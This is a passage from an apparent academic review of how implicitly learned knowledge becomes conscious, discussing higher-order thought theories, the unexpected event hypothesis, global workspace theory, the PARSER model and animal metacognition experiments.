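After four strings the uncertainty is 7.5, so a string with a familiarity 10 points above the average might easily turn out to be ordinary. After 36 strings the uncertainty is only 2.5. The same 10 points are now four times the uncertainty, so the person can be much surer that the string is more familiar than most.

The associations that produce the feeling do not have to change. By learning about their own feelings, the person has come to know *that* they can tell the strings apart. They need no feedback on their answers, which avoids one of the problems with training a network to bet. But many different fragments could produce a familiarity of 60, so the person cannot tell from the feeling what the pattern is.

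This account seems to conflict with the finding that guesses did not turn into intuitions. The two may be compatible, because Dienes and Scott compared one pass through 58 strings with the next, and in the calculation most of the uncertainty has gone by the end of the first pass. A study by Allwood, Granhag and Johansson fits the idea that practice improves calibration. Dienes and Perner report that in a task with few trials, people's confidence poorly predicted their accuracy, and their guesses were better than chance. In a task with more trials, confidence predicted accuracy much better, and guesses were no better than chance. The tasks also used different grammars, however, so practice may not explain the difference.

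Familiarity could also lead people to the pattern indirectly. Dienes suggests that if one part of a string feels more familiar than the rest, a person can form a rule to explain why, and then test it. He expects a rule found this way to be conscious, because the person has considered it as a hypothesis and had to distinguish what might be true from what is true. Unlike a connection weight, the rule also exists as a pattern of activation, which other parts of the brain can receive.

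This partly answers Esser and colleagues' complaint that theories based on knowing that one knows do not explain how learners discover a pattern. It does not explain why some people start looking for a rule while others with the same feeling never do. For the original question, it means that a stronger association may produce a clearer feeling, but people still have to learn what the feeling indicates and form a further representation of the pattern in order to know it.

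### The same accuracy with different awareness

If awareness depends on a higher-order thought, two people could know the same amount about something but differ in how aware they are of it. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2006 vision experiment in which Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham briefly showed people a square or a diamond, followed by a surrounding shape that made it hard to see. People said which shape had appeared and whether they had seen it or were guessing. They were equally accurate at two different delays between the shapes, but more often said they had seen the shape when the delay was longer. Brain scans showed more activity at the longer delay in part of the prefrontal cortex, which Dienes mentions as a possible location for accurate higher-order thoughts.

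Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo repeated the experiment in 2012 and found the same difference in awareness. But they argued that people had been relying on different features of the display at the two delays. When they made sure people used the same feature at both delays, the difference disappeared.

Equal accuracy also does not guarantee that the first-order information is the same. Suppose the evidence for the correct shape is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 at the short delay, and both double at the long delay. A person who chooses whichever shape the evidence favours will be right 69% of the time at either delay. If they say they saw the shape whenever the evidence is stronger than 1.5 in either direction, they will say so on 18% of trials at the short delay and 51% at the long one. A higher-order theorist could reply that something has to apply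 the cut-off, and that a higher-order process does this. The experiment alone cannot show whether applying a cut-off involves a thought about one's own mind.

The nearest equivalent in learning is the grammar experiment by Persaud and colleagues. People who had been told the rules bet much better than others but were no more accurate. However, they had also learned something different, so a difference in awareness alone may not explain their better bets.

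### Thinking that one knows when one does not

A thought can be about something that does not exist, so a person could have a thought about seeing red without seeing anything. The philosopher Ned Block has pressed this objection against Rosenthal's claim that such a thought makes the seeing conscious. If the person still experiences red, the thought seems to produce the experience alone, and it is odd to say that it makes another state conscious when there is no other state. If the person has no experience, a higher-order thought is not enough for consciousness.

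Rosenthal accepts that the person would have the experience. In his view, consciousness consists in how a person's mental life appears to them, and it can appear to include a state that is not there. Dienes and Perner welcome this consequence and use it to explain hypnotic hallucinations, in which people may think they see something or feel pain without the corresponding first-order state. They predict that this happens most to people who strongly expect the experience and have vivid imaginations, and these traits do predict how people respond to hypnosis. But the same traits might equally help people produce the first-order state itself, so this evidence does not show that the state is absent.

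Other philosophers reply that the higher-order representation is part of the state it represents, and so cannot exist without that state. This rules out a higher-order thought with no target, but it is less clear that it rules out one that misdescribes its target, for example by representing an experience of pink as one of red.

The problem is easier to deal with for knowledge than for experience, because nobody can know something false. Someone who confidently applies a wrong rule to letter strings thinks they know the rule, but they have no such knowledge, conscious or unconscious. Dienes therefore requires showing that a person has knowledge before asking whether it is conscious.

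Even so, a true thought that one knows something may have little to do with the knowledge. A participant who expects to be good at such tasks might, for that reason alone, feel sure of every answer, including the correct ones. They would feel just as sure if they had learned nothing. The zero-correlation criterion helps here, since this person would be no more accurate when more confident. Familiarity is a better basis for confidence because it depends on what the person has learned, but it can mislead too. If an experimenter chose ungrammatical strings that shared more fragments with the training strings than the grammatical ones did, people could become calibrated to their feelings of familiarity in the same way and be confidently wrong.

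## The unexpected event hypothesis: surprise at one's own behaviour

In *The route from implicit learning to verbal expression* (2003), Frensch, Haider and colleagues proposed the unexpected event hypothesis, that people start looking for a rule when something about their own behaviour surprises them. Familiarity alone does not explain what makes them start.

Haider and Rose (2007) report in *How to investigate insight* that between 10% and 70% of participants in implicit learning experiments can describe the hidden regularity afterwards, depending on the conditions. Researchers usually exclude these people from their analyses because explicit knowledge would contaminate a study of implicit learning. Frensch and Haider wanted to know how these participants had acquired that knowledge.

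### From a surprise to a search

Suppose the asterisk always moves from location 3 to location 2. After enough practice, pressing the third button prepares the finger for the second. If there is a pause before the next asterisk, the finger may press the second button before the asterisk appears at location 2. The person believes the locations are random, so they cannot explain why they were right in advance.

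Haider and Rose suggest that this surprise makes people look for a cause. They might wonder whether they saw a flicker on the screen, whether location 2 comes up more often than the others, or whether it always follows location 3. Watching the next few asterisks will rule out some of these guesses. A person who confirms that location 2 always follows location 3 can then ask what follows location 2, and may soon work out the whole sequence.

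The surprise can also be milder. In *The interplay between unexpected events and behavior*, Lustig, Esser and Haider (2021) mention a feeling of fluency and an urge to respond before fully taking in the stimulus. The surprise need not come from implicit learning. In *The Role of Unexpected Events in the Emergence of Explicit Knowledge*, Esser (2017) gives the example of someone who notices early on that they never have to press the same button twice in a row.

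On this hypothesis, the search has no direct access to what the person has learned implicitly. It can use only what the person observes, such as the asterisks, their own keypresses and how the task feels. If it succeeds, it produces a new representation, which Esser describes as fully independent of the quality of the implicit one. The weight from "3 now" to "2 next" does not change, but the person also has the thought that 2 follows 3. This thought can be used differently from the weight. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2025), in *How Implicit Sequence Learning and Explicit Sequence Knowledge Are Expressed*, describe how people who know a fully predictable sequence can switch from reacting to each stimulus to carrying out a planned series of responses.

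The search can also end before the participant discovers the sequence. Lustig (2022), in *The transition from implicit to explicit knowledge representations in implicit sequence learning*, notes that this happens if another explanation seems more plausible, for example if the experimenter has said that early keypresses come from lapses of attention.

The unexpected event hypothesis may explain why native speakers so often cannot state the rules of their grammar, which Karmiloff-Smith's theory did not explain. They expect to speak their language fluently, so their fluency gives them no reason to look for those rules. Karmiloff-Smith thought that reliable success was enough to start redescription. Frensch and Haider's participants also succeed, but they start searching only when they do better than they can explain or suddenly do worse.

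General research on surprise supports part of the sequence. Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, in *The cognitive-evolutionary model of surprise*, conclude that an unexpected event interrupts what people are doing and draws their attention, and that people often then analyse its cause. But an unexpected event need not lead to a search for its cause. Lustig and colleagues compare the hypothesis with event segmentation theory, which holds that people respond to an unexpected event by simply forming a new set of memory representations for the current situation. A participant could likewise accept that the task has become easier and carry on.

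### Small errors and large errors

The original hypothesis did not say where people's expectations about themselves come from, or how badly an event has to violate them. Esser and colleagues tried to fill this gap in 2021 by proposing that people learn to predict how fast, accurate and fluent their responses will be, starting from their experience with similar tasks. After responding, they compare the prediction with what happened and use the difference to improve the next prediction. A small error only adjusts the expectation, but a large error against a strong expectation prompts people to consider whether they need a different model of the task.

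The size of the error and the strength of the expectation might combine as in this invented example. Suppose that after several blocks a participant expects to average 420 milliseconds over the next ten trials, with a standard deviation of 10, but averages 410. They would expect to be off by about this much even if nothing had changed, and a little more practice would also explain the difference. They lower their expectation slightly and carry on.

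The experimenter then replaces the sequence with random locations. Suppose that the participant still expects about 420 milliseconds, but now averages 470. They could conclude that they have suddenly got worse at pressing buttons, but it is more sensible to ask whether something about the task has changed. If it has, their average could be almost anything, so let its standard deviation be 100 instead of 10. For an error of *e* milliseconds and an expectation with standard deviation *s*, the evidence favours a change by a factor of

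(*s* / 100) × exp[(*e*² / 2)(1/*s*² − 1/100²)]

With an error of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is about 0.16, so the evidence favours "no change" by six to one. With an error of 50, it is about 24,000. If the participant had started with a vague expectation, with a standard deviation of 50, the same error of 50 would give a ratio of only 0.73, and they would have little reason to suspect a change. In Esser and colleagues' terms, they would adjust a weak expectation without discovering a sequence.

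After realising that something has changed, the participant still has to think of the possibility that the earlier trials followed a sequence. They can confirm this only if they remember enough of those trials or if the sequence returns.

A "strong" expectation can mean two things here, with opposite effects. In the calculation, it means a precise prediction, which makes an error easier to detect. But it could also mean a firm belief that the locations are random and will stay random. A participant who initially thought a change was a million times less likely than no change would still favour no change by about 40 to 1 after an error of 50 milliseconds. Experimenters who vary the strength of people's expectations, as Esser and colleagues want them to, would need to distinguish between these two kinds of strength.

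The extension also makes it harder to explain how people discover a sequence that continues without interruption, as it does in many experiments. People speed up gradually in these experiments, and if their expectations keep pace, those expectations are never far wrong. Esser and colleagues themselves say that faster responses, fewer mistakes and growing fluency are compatible with ordinary practice. People who discover an uninterrupted sequence must therefore have been surprised by something else, perhaps an early keypress.

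Some participants find the sequence before they can have learned much. Schwager, Rünger and colleagues (2012), in *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, speculate that some people look at successive trials together instead of treating each as a separate task, and so notice sooner that the locations are not random.

### How it differs from a second network

Frensch and Haider agree with Cleeremans that implicit knowledge does not itself become conscious. In Cleeremans's model, however, the second network learns gradually, trial by trial. On the unexpected event hypothesis, a large error starts a search, and Esser expects people to need only a few trials from then to form a full explicit representation.

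A sudden discovery would fit the unexpected event hypothesis but would not rule out Cleeremans's model. Esser and colleagues accept that slow learning can also produce an abrupt change, as it did in McClelland's balance-scale network. A search also doesn't have to be quick. Someone who tests one guess after another about a complicated sequence may take a long time and find it piece by piece.

The accounts also differ in how much the person must first have learned implicitly. Esser says that Cleeremans's first network must be mostly right before the second can learn that the first has learned something. This is roughly true of high bets, but in the first 2007 simulation the second network began to learn about the first much earlier. The unexpected event hypothesis requires no implicit knowledge, since noticing that no button repeats can be enough. Implicit knowledge can still help. Schwager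 and colleagues expect stronger knowledge to produce more distinct surprises, such as very fast or premature correct responses, and so to start more searches. If so, practice and explicit knowledge could be correlated in an experiment even though no association became conscious by growing stronger.

The largest difference is that a successful search gives the person structural knowledge, because it finds the sequence, while Cleeremans's betting networks gain only judgement knowledge.

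Esser also describes people who suspect a pattern but do not work it out, because they find it too complicated or are not interested enough. They can tell the experimenter that there was a sequence, and can look for one from the beginning the next time they do such a task, but they cannot produce it backwards. Esser calls this judgement knowledge, which is different from being sure that a particular asterisk will appear at location 2.

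The hypothesis does not explain how people can become confident in individual answers without finding a rule, as participants did in Dienes and Scott's grammar experiment. A mechanism like Cleeremans's, or one that learns what familiarity means, could explain this. Both this kind of process and the kind the hypothesis describes may therefore occur in the same person.

### What the monitor has to detect

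The hypothesis requires a monitor within the person that compares what they expected with what happened. If this monitor responds to the effects of implicit learning, it may seem to need access to what the person has learned.

A person can notice their own early keypress without having access to the association that caused it. They can feel their finger move and, like an onlooker, see where the asterisk appears. Noticing an effect does not require access to its cause, just as a driver can notice that a car pulls to the left without knowing why.

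Changes in speed are harder to notice. In a pilot test with 16 people, Schwager and colleagues sometimes shortened the pause before the next stimulus by 200 milliseconds on three trials in a row. People said the last trial had been faster than usual 51% of the time, compared with 32% after ordinary trials. When the pause was only 100 milliseconds shorter, they said so 35% of the time. People may be better at sensing changes in their own responses than in the timing of the task, but the 50-millisecond slowing in the example might still go unnoticed. The 22-millisecond difference that Curran found in amnesic patients would be even harder to detect.

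A feeling of fluency requires more from the monitor than an early keypress does, because fluency is not visible from outside. Something in the system has to register how easily its own processing is going, perhaps from how quickly one activation exceeds the others. This is information about the first-order process, much like the input to Cleeremans's second network, but it need not include anything about the sequence. The monitor could register that the task is easier than expected even if its signal did not distinguish "2 follows 3" from "4 follows 3".

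The monitor can therefore work with access to the effects of the knowledge, and sometimes to a general property of the processing, but without access to the knowledge's content. But it then needs a way to learn which levels of speed and fluency are normal. Esser and colleagues accept this, and in their extension they borrow the idea of learning about one's own performance from theories like Cleeremans's. They leave open whether people monitor speed, accuracy and fluency together, or only what they are paying attention to.

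### Becoming available or being learned again

If the search does not use the implicit knowledge, it is doubtful that this knowledge ever becomes available to the person. Suppose someone presses a button too early, starts watching the screen, and works out the sequence from the asterisks. Their implicit knowledge gave them a reason to look, but a friend's remark could have done the same. If the learned association then disappeared, they could still say that 2 follows 3. The *fact* has become available to them because they learned it a second time. Their first knowledge of it is still only knowledge in the system.

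This is clearest when the sequence changes. Schwager and colleagues point out that people who search may then find the new sequence, as some of their participants did. The sequence these participants could report was not the one that had originally made them faster.

This would not be redescription in Karmiloff-Smith's sense either, because redescription recodes knowledge the learner already has. If the screen went blank just after the surprise, a learner who could redescribe the association could still work out what follows location 3, while one who depended on the asterisks could use only those they remembered.

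But behaviour can reveal more than that something unusual has happened. Some people cannot recall a door code until they put their hand to the keypad and watch which keys they press. A participant in front of a blank screen could similarly press the third button, let the next finger move, and see that it goes to the second. An early keypress during the task gives the same clue. The person's guess that 2 follows 3 would then come from their implicit knowledge, through watching their own hand, and it would be misleading to say that they had merely learned the sequence again. Kanai and colleagues similarly suggest that one brain region could infer another's process from its inputs and outputs, though here the outputs are movements.

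A person surprised at suddenly slowing down gets no such clue, because the surprise does not show which location they had expected. The hypothesis therefore covers both cases in which the implicit knowledge only starts the search and cases in which it also supplies part of what the person discovers, for which "fully independent" is too strong a description.

Esser and colleagues also leave the question open. They discuss global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. At one point they suggest that the surprise helps the implicit representation compete for this availability. Elsewhere they say that the conflict between expectation and experience enters the workspace, and that the person then learns the sequence independently. In the first case the surprise would give the person access to what they had already learned, and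 in the second it would lead them to learn it again.

Esser traces the hypothesis to Dienes and Perner's idea that people can learn about their own knowledge by observing what they do. Someone who has found the sequence may think, "I must have known this all along." They may be right, but this is an inference, like the one about having seen the word "butter", and on Rosenthal's theory the inference would not make the earlier knowledge conscious.

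To find out whether the search uses implicit knowledge, an experimenter could compare a group that has implicit knowledge of the sequence from training with a group that has none. Both groups would be told that there is something to find and then shown the same asterisks. If the search does not use implicit knowledge, both groups should find the sequence equally quickly. If the trained group is faster, and its first guesses are the transitions it had learned best, then the search is using that knowledge.

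## Accounts on which no metarepresentation is needed

Cleeremans's second network, Dienes and Perner's higher-order thoughts and the monitor in the unexpected event hypothesis all represent something about the learner. Other researchers think, as Cleeremans once did, that learners can gain access to what they have learned without such representations.

### Stronger, more stable and more distinct representations

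Cleeremans and Jiménez (2001), in *Implicit learning and consciousness*, proposed that conscious and unconscious knowledge differ only in degree, depending on the quality of a person's representations. They used "representations" to mean patterns of activation, which improve as practice changes the weights.

One aspect of quality is strength, meaning how many units take part in an activation and how active they are. Another is stability, meaning how long the system can keep an activation going. Other processes have little time to use an expectation that vanishes when the left light does.

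The third is distinctiveness, or how little an activation overlaps with the activations for similar things. In Nissen and Bullemer's ten-item sequence, an asterisk that has moved from 4 to 2 always goes to 3 next, but one that has moved from 3 to 2 never does. Suppose that a network represents the current location with an activation of 1 and the previous location with a fainter activation *c*. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the overlap between the patterns for "4, then 2" and "3, then 2" is

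1 / (1 + *c*²)

If *c* is 0.3, the overlap is 0.92, and a little noise would make the patterns hard to tell apart. If *c* is 1, the overlap is only 0.5.

Cleeremans and Jiménez predict that knowledge passes through three stages as its quality improves. At first the activation is weak and can speed up a response only in combination with something else, such as the asterisk on the screen. The person cannot control it, because "you cannot control what you cannot identify as distinct from something else". With practice, the activation can determine a response by itself, and the person can hold it back or put it into words, so the knowledge is explicit. After much more practice, the knowledge becomes automatic, meaning the person can no longer stop it from affecting what they do. They can still become aware of it, as people notice that they are walking when they stumble.

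The order makes sense if consciousness exists to give people flexible control over their behaviour. Weak knowledge can do little harm, and very well-practised knowledge is usually right, so control matters most for knowledge between the two. Cleeremans and Jiménez mention addiction as an exception, because the automatic behaviour is harmful.

The best argument for this account is that it explains very different abilities by the same gradual process. Where infants look suggests that they expect a hidden object to reappear well before they start reaching for hidden objects. Munakata and colleagues trained a network to predict where a moving object would come out from behind a screen, and its representation of the hidden object grew stronger with training. If looking requires a weaker representation than reaching does, infants need not suddenly acquire the concept that objects continue to exist.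 Similarly, someone might know a sequence well enough to respond faster but not well enough to produce it.

The account explains how better prediction could make the next event accessible, but not how the learner comes to represent that the right light follows the left one, or that they know this.

Cleeremans and Jiménez could reply that they never considered quality sufficient, since a person must also attend to the activation and connect it with whatever else they are conscious of. Someone might clearly expect the right light and dismiss the expectation as a whim. Cleeremans and Jiménez said they were leaving open what happens to high-quality representations after they form.

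High quality does not distinguish a system that is aware of something from one that is merely sensitive to it, since a simple detector can also have strong, stable and distinct states. Cleeremans later added the second network to fill this gap. This change also reversed the order of events: in the 2001 account, a person first became aware of a representation and could then learn about it and recode it, whereas in the radical plasticity thesis, learning about the representation makes the person aware of it. In 2001, Cleeremans and Jiménez had found it hard to accept that computations on unconscious representations could produce experience, but the later theory implies something close to this.

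### Broadcasting to the rest of the brain

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, what matters is how widely the brain shares a representation. As Dehaene (2026) summarised the theory in a lecture, many specialised processors work in parallel, for example on recognising faces or on spatial orientation. At any moment, a single coalition of them sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the other processors.

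On this theory, a person is conscious of the left light because the processes for speech, memory and planning can all use the information that it is there. Nothing has to represent the fact that the person sees it. This is very close to what Clark and Karmiloff-Smith meant by knowledge for the system. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) proposes that people need consciousness to keep information in mind for long, to combine mental operations in new ways and to act intentionally without a prompt. A participant who recites the asterisk sequence backwards does all three.

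The workspace broadcasts activity, so it could broadcast the activity that a weight produces, but not the weight itself. If "right next" reaches the workspace, speech processes receive it too, and the person can say "right" before the light appears. So the theory easily explains access to the next event.

The workspace may also enable a participant to discover the regularity. Suppose that a participant looks away from the screen and imagines the left light. If the learned association responds to an imagined light as it does to a real one, it will activate "right next". The participant then has "left" and "right" in mind together and can combine them into the thought that right follows left. This thought would draw on what they had already learned, but they would not have to read the weight or represent any of their own mental states. However, a weak association may respond only to a real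 light, as Cleeremans and Jiménez would expect, or it may affect the finger without producing anything that the workspace can broadcast.

Another problem is how the activation gets into the workspace. Esser and colleagues explain that a signal normally has to be strong and receive extra activation from attention. A loud noise can get in through strength alone, but they consider this unlikely for an implicitly learned association. Attention would have to favour the association before the person knew there was anything to attend to. They think surprise solves this problem. Alternatively, the attention participants already give to the task may sometimes help the prediction by accident.

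In *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition*, Shea and Frith argue that the workspace cannot work well by broadcasting alone. It receives information from very different systems, and that information may conflict. For example, someone deciding whether to offer a handshake has to combine an estimate of how easily they can reach the other person's hand with a guess about whether the other person expects it. To weigh the two against each other, the workspace needs information about how reliable each one is.

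For example, suppose that a participant's learned association suggests that the next light will be on the right, and that such suggestions are correct 60% of the time. The participant also remembers the last few trials, and this memory suggests the left, with 90% reliability. If the workspace received only "right" and "left", it would have no reason to prefer either. If it also received the reliabilities, and the two sources were independent, the odds in favour of left would be

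(0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4) = 6

Shea and Frith therefore expect every representation in the workspace to carry a confidence rating. They accept that a system could reason without tracking reliability, but argue that it would make worse decisions. They cite evidence that the brain weighs sources by reliability elsewhere, as when it combines sight with touch, which makes it plausible that the workspace does so too. But the brain combines sight and touch automatically, so weighing by confidence cannot be what distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing.

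A confidence rating requires less than a higher-order thought. Shea and Frith compare "John is uncertain" with "John is sure that Tehran is the capital of Iran". Both describe John's state of mind, but only the second repeats what he believes. A confidence rating is like the first, because it indicates how reliable a representation is without restating its content. But it is still a representation of another representation, so if Shea and Frith are right, a workspace that works well contains simple metarepresentations. Cleeremans and colleagues cite Shea and Frith's argument in support of reconciling workspace theory with higher-order theories.

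These ratings would give a person some access to their own knowledge, which broadcasting alone does not provide. A participant could broadcast "right next" and say "right" without any idea whether they knew the answer or were guessing.

### Learning that changes what people perceive

The psychologists Pierre Perruchet and Annie Vinter do not think that people have implicit knowledge, so they reject the question of how it becomes conscious. In their view, mental life consists of conscious representations and the unconscious biological processes that produce them. Learning changes these processes, which changes how people perceive things.

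Suppose someone repeatedly hears a tone just before an unpleasant event, later forgets that the two went together, but still avoids the tone. Perruchet and Vinter think it is enough to explain this that the tone itself has become unpleasant. On their account, the person no longer needs any knowledge of the relation between the tone and the event. Alternatively, the person could unconsciously remember the pairing and unconsciously infer from it that something unpleasant is coming.

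They developed PARSER, a computer program that simulates how listeners find the words in continuous speech, to show how far such changes could go. Saffran and colleagues had played people a stream of syllables made of six invented three-syllable words, with no pauses between them. Listeners could afterwards tell the words from other combinations of the same syllables better than chance, even if they had been drawing on a computer while the syllables played. Eight-month-old infants also learned to distinguish words from non-words in a similar stream.

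PARSER reads one to three units at a time, to simulate a limited attention span. At first the units are single syllables. The units it reads together become a chunk with a weight of 1. The weight rises by 1 each time the program reads the same chunk again, and falls by 0.05 each time it reads a different one. The weights measure how strongly each chunk is stored in memory, and do not connect one unit to another. A chunk counts as a single unit only while its weight is at least 1, and it disappears if its weight falls to 0.

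This example uses three invented words, "tibo", "leku" and "gama". The stream begins *tibolekutibogamalekugamatibogama*. Each row shows what the program takes in and the weights of its chunks afterwards.

| Taken in | tibo | lekuti | boga | maleku | gama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ti bo | 1.00 | | | | |
| le ku ti | 0.95 | 1.00 | | | |
| bo ga | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | | |
| ma le ku | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | |
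| ga ma | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| ti bo | 1.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ga ma | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.95 |

Three of the first five chunks cross the boundary between two words. But "bo" always follows "ti", whereas "ga" follows "bo" only some of the time, so the program is more likely to take in "tibo" again than "boga". By the last row, "tibo" and "gama" have become units. When "tibogama" next occurs, the program will take in "tibo" whole and have little chance to strengthen "boga", which will disappear after sixteen more steps.

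PARSER's limited attention and memory help it learn. If it took in the whole stream at once, it would not find any parts, and if it never forgot anything, it would keep "boga" and "lekuti" permanently. In Perruchet and Vinter's simulations, PARSER found all the words before the end of the material that Saffran's participants had heard. It could match the participants' performance after processing only 3 to 5% of the syllables.

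Researchers have also compared PARSER with networks that learn to predict the next syllable. According to *Chunking or not chunking?*, Giroux and Rey had adults listen to an artificial language for either two or ten minutes. Only the ten-minute group recognised words better than part-words, which join the end of one word to the beginning of the next. That group was no better at recognising part-words than the two-minute group. Unlike the prediction network, PARSER predicted this result.

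Another experiment is harder to explain with PARSER. Endress and Mehler made each word of their language by changing one syllable of a "phantom word" that listeners never heard. If the phantom were "tibolu", the words might include "tiboga", "timalu" and "kubolu". Listeners did not come to prefer the real words to the phantom, however long they listened. They even preferred the phantom to part-words they had heard. PARSER can store "tibo" and "bolu", which might make the phantom seem familiar. But it should eventually store the real words as wholes, and the model should then predict a preference for them over the phantom.

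Learners can also find words without storing chunks. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* describes networks that, after training without labelled examples, detected three-syllable words in a stream like Saffran's. This is compatible with Perruchet and Vinter's claim that conscious percepts and simple associative learning are enough to explain how people find words. They do not claim that finding words requires consciousness, and PARSER is presumably not conscious.

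Cleeremans and Jiménez object that learning has side effects that people may be unaware of. Someone who learns about cats also learns a little about dogs, because the two representations share connections. They compare theories like Perruchet and Vinter's to a picture of the mind based on Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who can describe all his internal states in detail.

Perruchet and Vinter can accept such side effects as changes in the brain, but not as knowledge. They compare memory to a photographic slide, which is only a pattern of coloured dots from which the picture can be produced again when someone projects it. On the opposite view, a map in a locked drawer is still a map of a city. PARSER shows that the choice between these views may matter little. The program keeps "boga" at a weight of 0.80, too low to affect what it takes in. Perruchet and Vinter concede that this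 looks like an unconscious representation, but reply that it has no function until it matches something in the stream. The same is true of a connection weight until activation passes through it. Whether or not we call such states knowledge, they affect what the learner will later perceive, and the learner cannot report them.

On this account, the next asterisk becomes accessible as part of a larger percept. Someone who has formed the chunk "3, then 2" may experience the first asterisk as the beginning of a familiar movement. The regularity becomes accessible only in pieces, and the chunk does not give the person access to the fact that they know anything. They could notice and report that the movement goes from the third place to the second, but would not thereby know the whole sequence or the diagram behind an artificial grammar. This fits the finding that people can often describe some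 of what they have learned, but not enough to explain how well they perform.

### Feelings of knowing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that a person or an animal can evaluate its own thinking without representing that it thinks. Someone trying to remember Elton John's real name may feel strongly that they know it, although it will not come to mind. Most people could put this into words, but in Proust's view they do not need to, because the feeling itself prompts them to keep trying, check or give up. It can be strong or weak, pleasant or unpleasant, and they can have it without the concept of memory, which they would need to think "I remember this".

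Such feelings can arise from how a mental process is going, for example from how quickly an answer comes to mind. When the asterisk is at location 3, the small network activates "2 next" at 0.67 and "1 next" at 0.33. Because the two compete, a person with similar activations would probably respond more hesitantly than if only one location were active. Someone who has learned that quick, easy responses are usually right can rely on the feeling of ease without representing it as a sign of knowledge.

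On Dienes and Perner's theory, a person who does not represent themselves as knowing is not yet conscious of knowing anything. Proust is concerned with something more basic, which animals might have even without concepts of knowledge or belief.

Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, discuss many experiments in which animals make difficult perceptual judgements but can skip a trial by choosing an "uncertain" option. A dolphin, for example, learned to give one response to a high tone and another to any lower tone. It often skipped the trial when the lower tone was almost as high as the high tone.

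The dolphin may have felt uncertain, or it may have learned that some tones seldom earn a reward and skipped them just as it responded to the others. Fleming and colleagues accept that skipping a difficult trial is not in itself a judgement about another judgement.

Later experiments make the second explanation harder to accept. Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them either take a memory test or decline it for a smaller but certain reward. The monkeys had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not be reacting to those pictures. They were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not decline. Kornell, Son and Terrace found that monkeys that had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks also bet sensibly in a new memory task.

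Kepecs and Mainen measured how long an animal would wait for a reward after making a choice. Fleming and colleagues consider waiting time better evidence than the uncertain option because it provides both a decision and a separate measure of confidence on every trial. If the animal waits longer after correct choices, it has some information about its own accuracy.

However, the same evidence might determine both the choice and the wait. Suppose, as in the example of the square and the diamond at the short delay, that the evidence for the correct option has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the animal waits only if the evidence is stronger than 1.5 in either direction. It will then be right on 87% of the trials on which it waits and 65% of the others. It has information about its accuracy, but nothing in it needs to represent the choice or the fact that it made one.

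The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses explanations of this kind to argue that the animals are not evaluating their own minds. An animal can believe something more or less strongly, and feel anxious about an option that may go badly, while representing only things in the world.

A study of monkeys suggests that the evidence behind a choice is not always enough to explain the decision to skip a trial. According to *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Komura and colleagues temporarily silenced neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, while monkeys judged the direction of movement. The monkeys skipped more trials but were no less accurate. A single signal with a fixed cut-off would not explain this result, because weakening the signal should also have made their judgements less accurate. Silencing the neurons may have changed the cut-off instead. The decision to skip therefore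 depends partly on something separate from the judgement, but Fleming and colleagues warn that a separate representation is not necessarily a metarepresentation.

Kepecs and Mainen think it unfair to demand more evidence from animals than from people, since researchers usually assume that a person who reports uncertainty is using metacognition. One could conclude from this that the animals evaluate themselves too, or that people often do something simpler than researchers assume. The animal with the cut-off of 1.5 would do well at post-decision wagering, and its confidence would correlate with its accuracy, so its knowledge would not count as unconscious by the zero-correlation criterion. A person could therefore pass these tests of awareness without thinking "I know this".

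For Proust, a person's own knowledge becomes accessible to them in the practical sense that they can act differently when they know something than when they are guessing. They cannot learn from the feeling what comes next unless they already have an answer in mind, and they cannot learn from it why the answer is right. If a metarepresentation is any representation of another of the system's own states, a feeling that tracks how well someone is remembering may well be one. Proust denies only that the person must represent the state *as* a mental state. This puts Proust closer to Cleeremans, whose betting networks also have no concept of knowledge, than to Dienes and Perner.

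## Experiments on whether awareness follows practice or surprise

If awareness only requires a strong enough association, people who have practised a sequence equally should be equally likely to become able to report it. If it requires a surprise, equally practised groups could differ, and a group with less practice could even be more likely to report the sequence than one with more. Finding that awareness increases with practice would fit both views, since practice can also lead to more surprises. Experimenters have therefore tried to keep practice constant and vary only how surprising the task is.

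Experimenters can easily equalize practice, but equal practice does not guarantee equally strong associations. They can count how often location 2 followed location 3, but they have to infer the strength of the association from response times or predictions, both of which conscious knowledge also affects.

### Early keypresses and unexpected control

Lustig reports that Hilde Haider and Peter Frensch, in experiments published in 2005 and 2009, made early responses more common by using long pauses before the next stimulus and by having the computer generate early responses that seemed to come from the participant. Both methods led to more explicit knowledge. The long pauses are harder to interpret because they also give people more time to look for a pattern. The computer's responses are a better test of surprise because the participant's own associations did not cause them.

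But practice mattered here too. Schwager and colleagues reported that the computer's early responses helped people discover the rule more later in training than in the first blocks. Perhaps a correct early response looks like luck at first and only later seems to need an explanation. Someone who thinks awareness depends on the strength of associations could reply that the associations were by then almost strong enough to become conscious anyway.

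*The Emergence of Explicit Knowledge in a Serial Reaction Time Task* also cites Haider and Frensch's 2005 paper for the idea that another explanation, such as a lapse of attention, can end the search. The strength of an association alone gives no reason to expect this, because believing that one's attention lapsed does not weaken the association.

Lustig describes another series of experiments in which every keypress produced a tone. At first the tones followed a fixed sequence but the keypresses did not, so no key had a tone of its own. The experimenters then introduced a sequence of keypresses that matched the tones, and people suddenly found that they could produce the sounds they had been hearing. These people acquired more explicit knowledge than a control group. When the experimenters left out everyone with mainly explicit knowledge, the groups hardly differed, which suggests that the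 surprise had little effect on implicit learning. However, the groups did not differ in explicit knowledge when the keys produced shapes instead of tones. Lustig suggests that the shapes were less noticeable and interfered with the main task.

### Replacing the sequence

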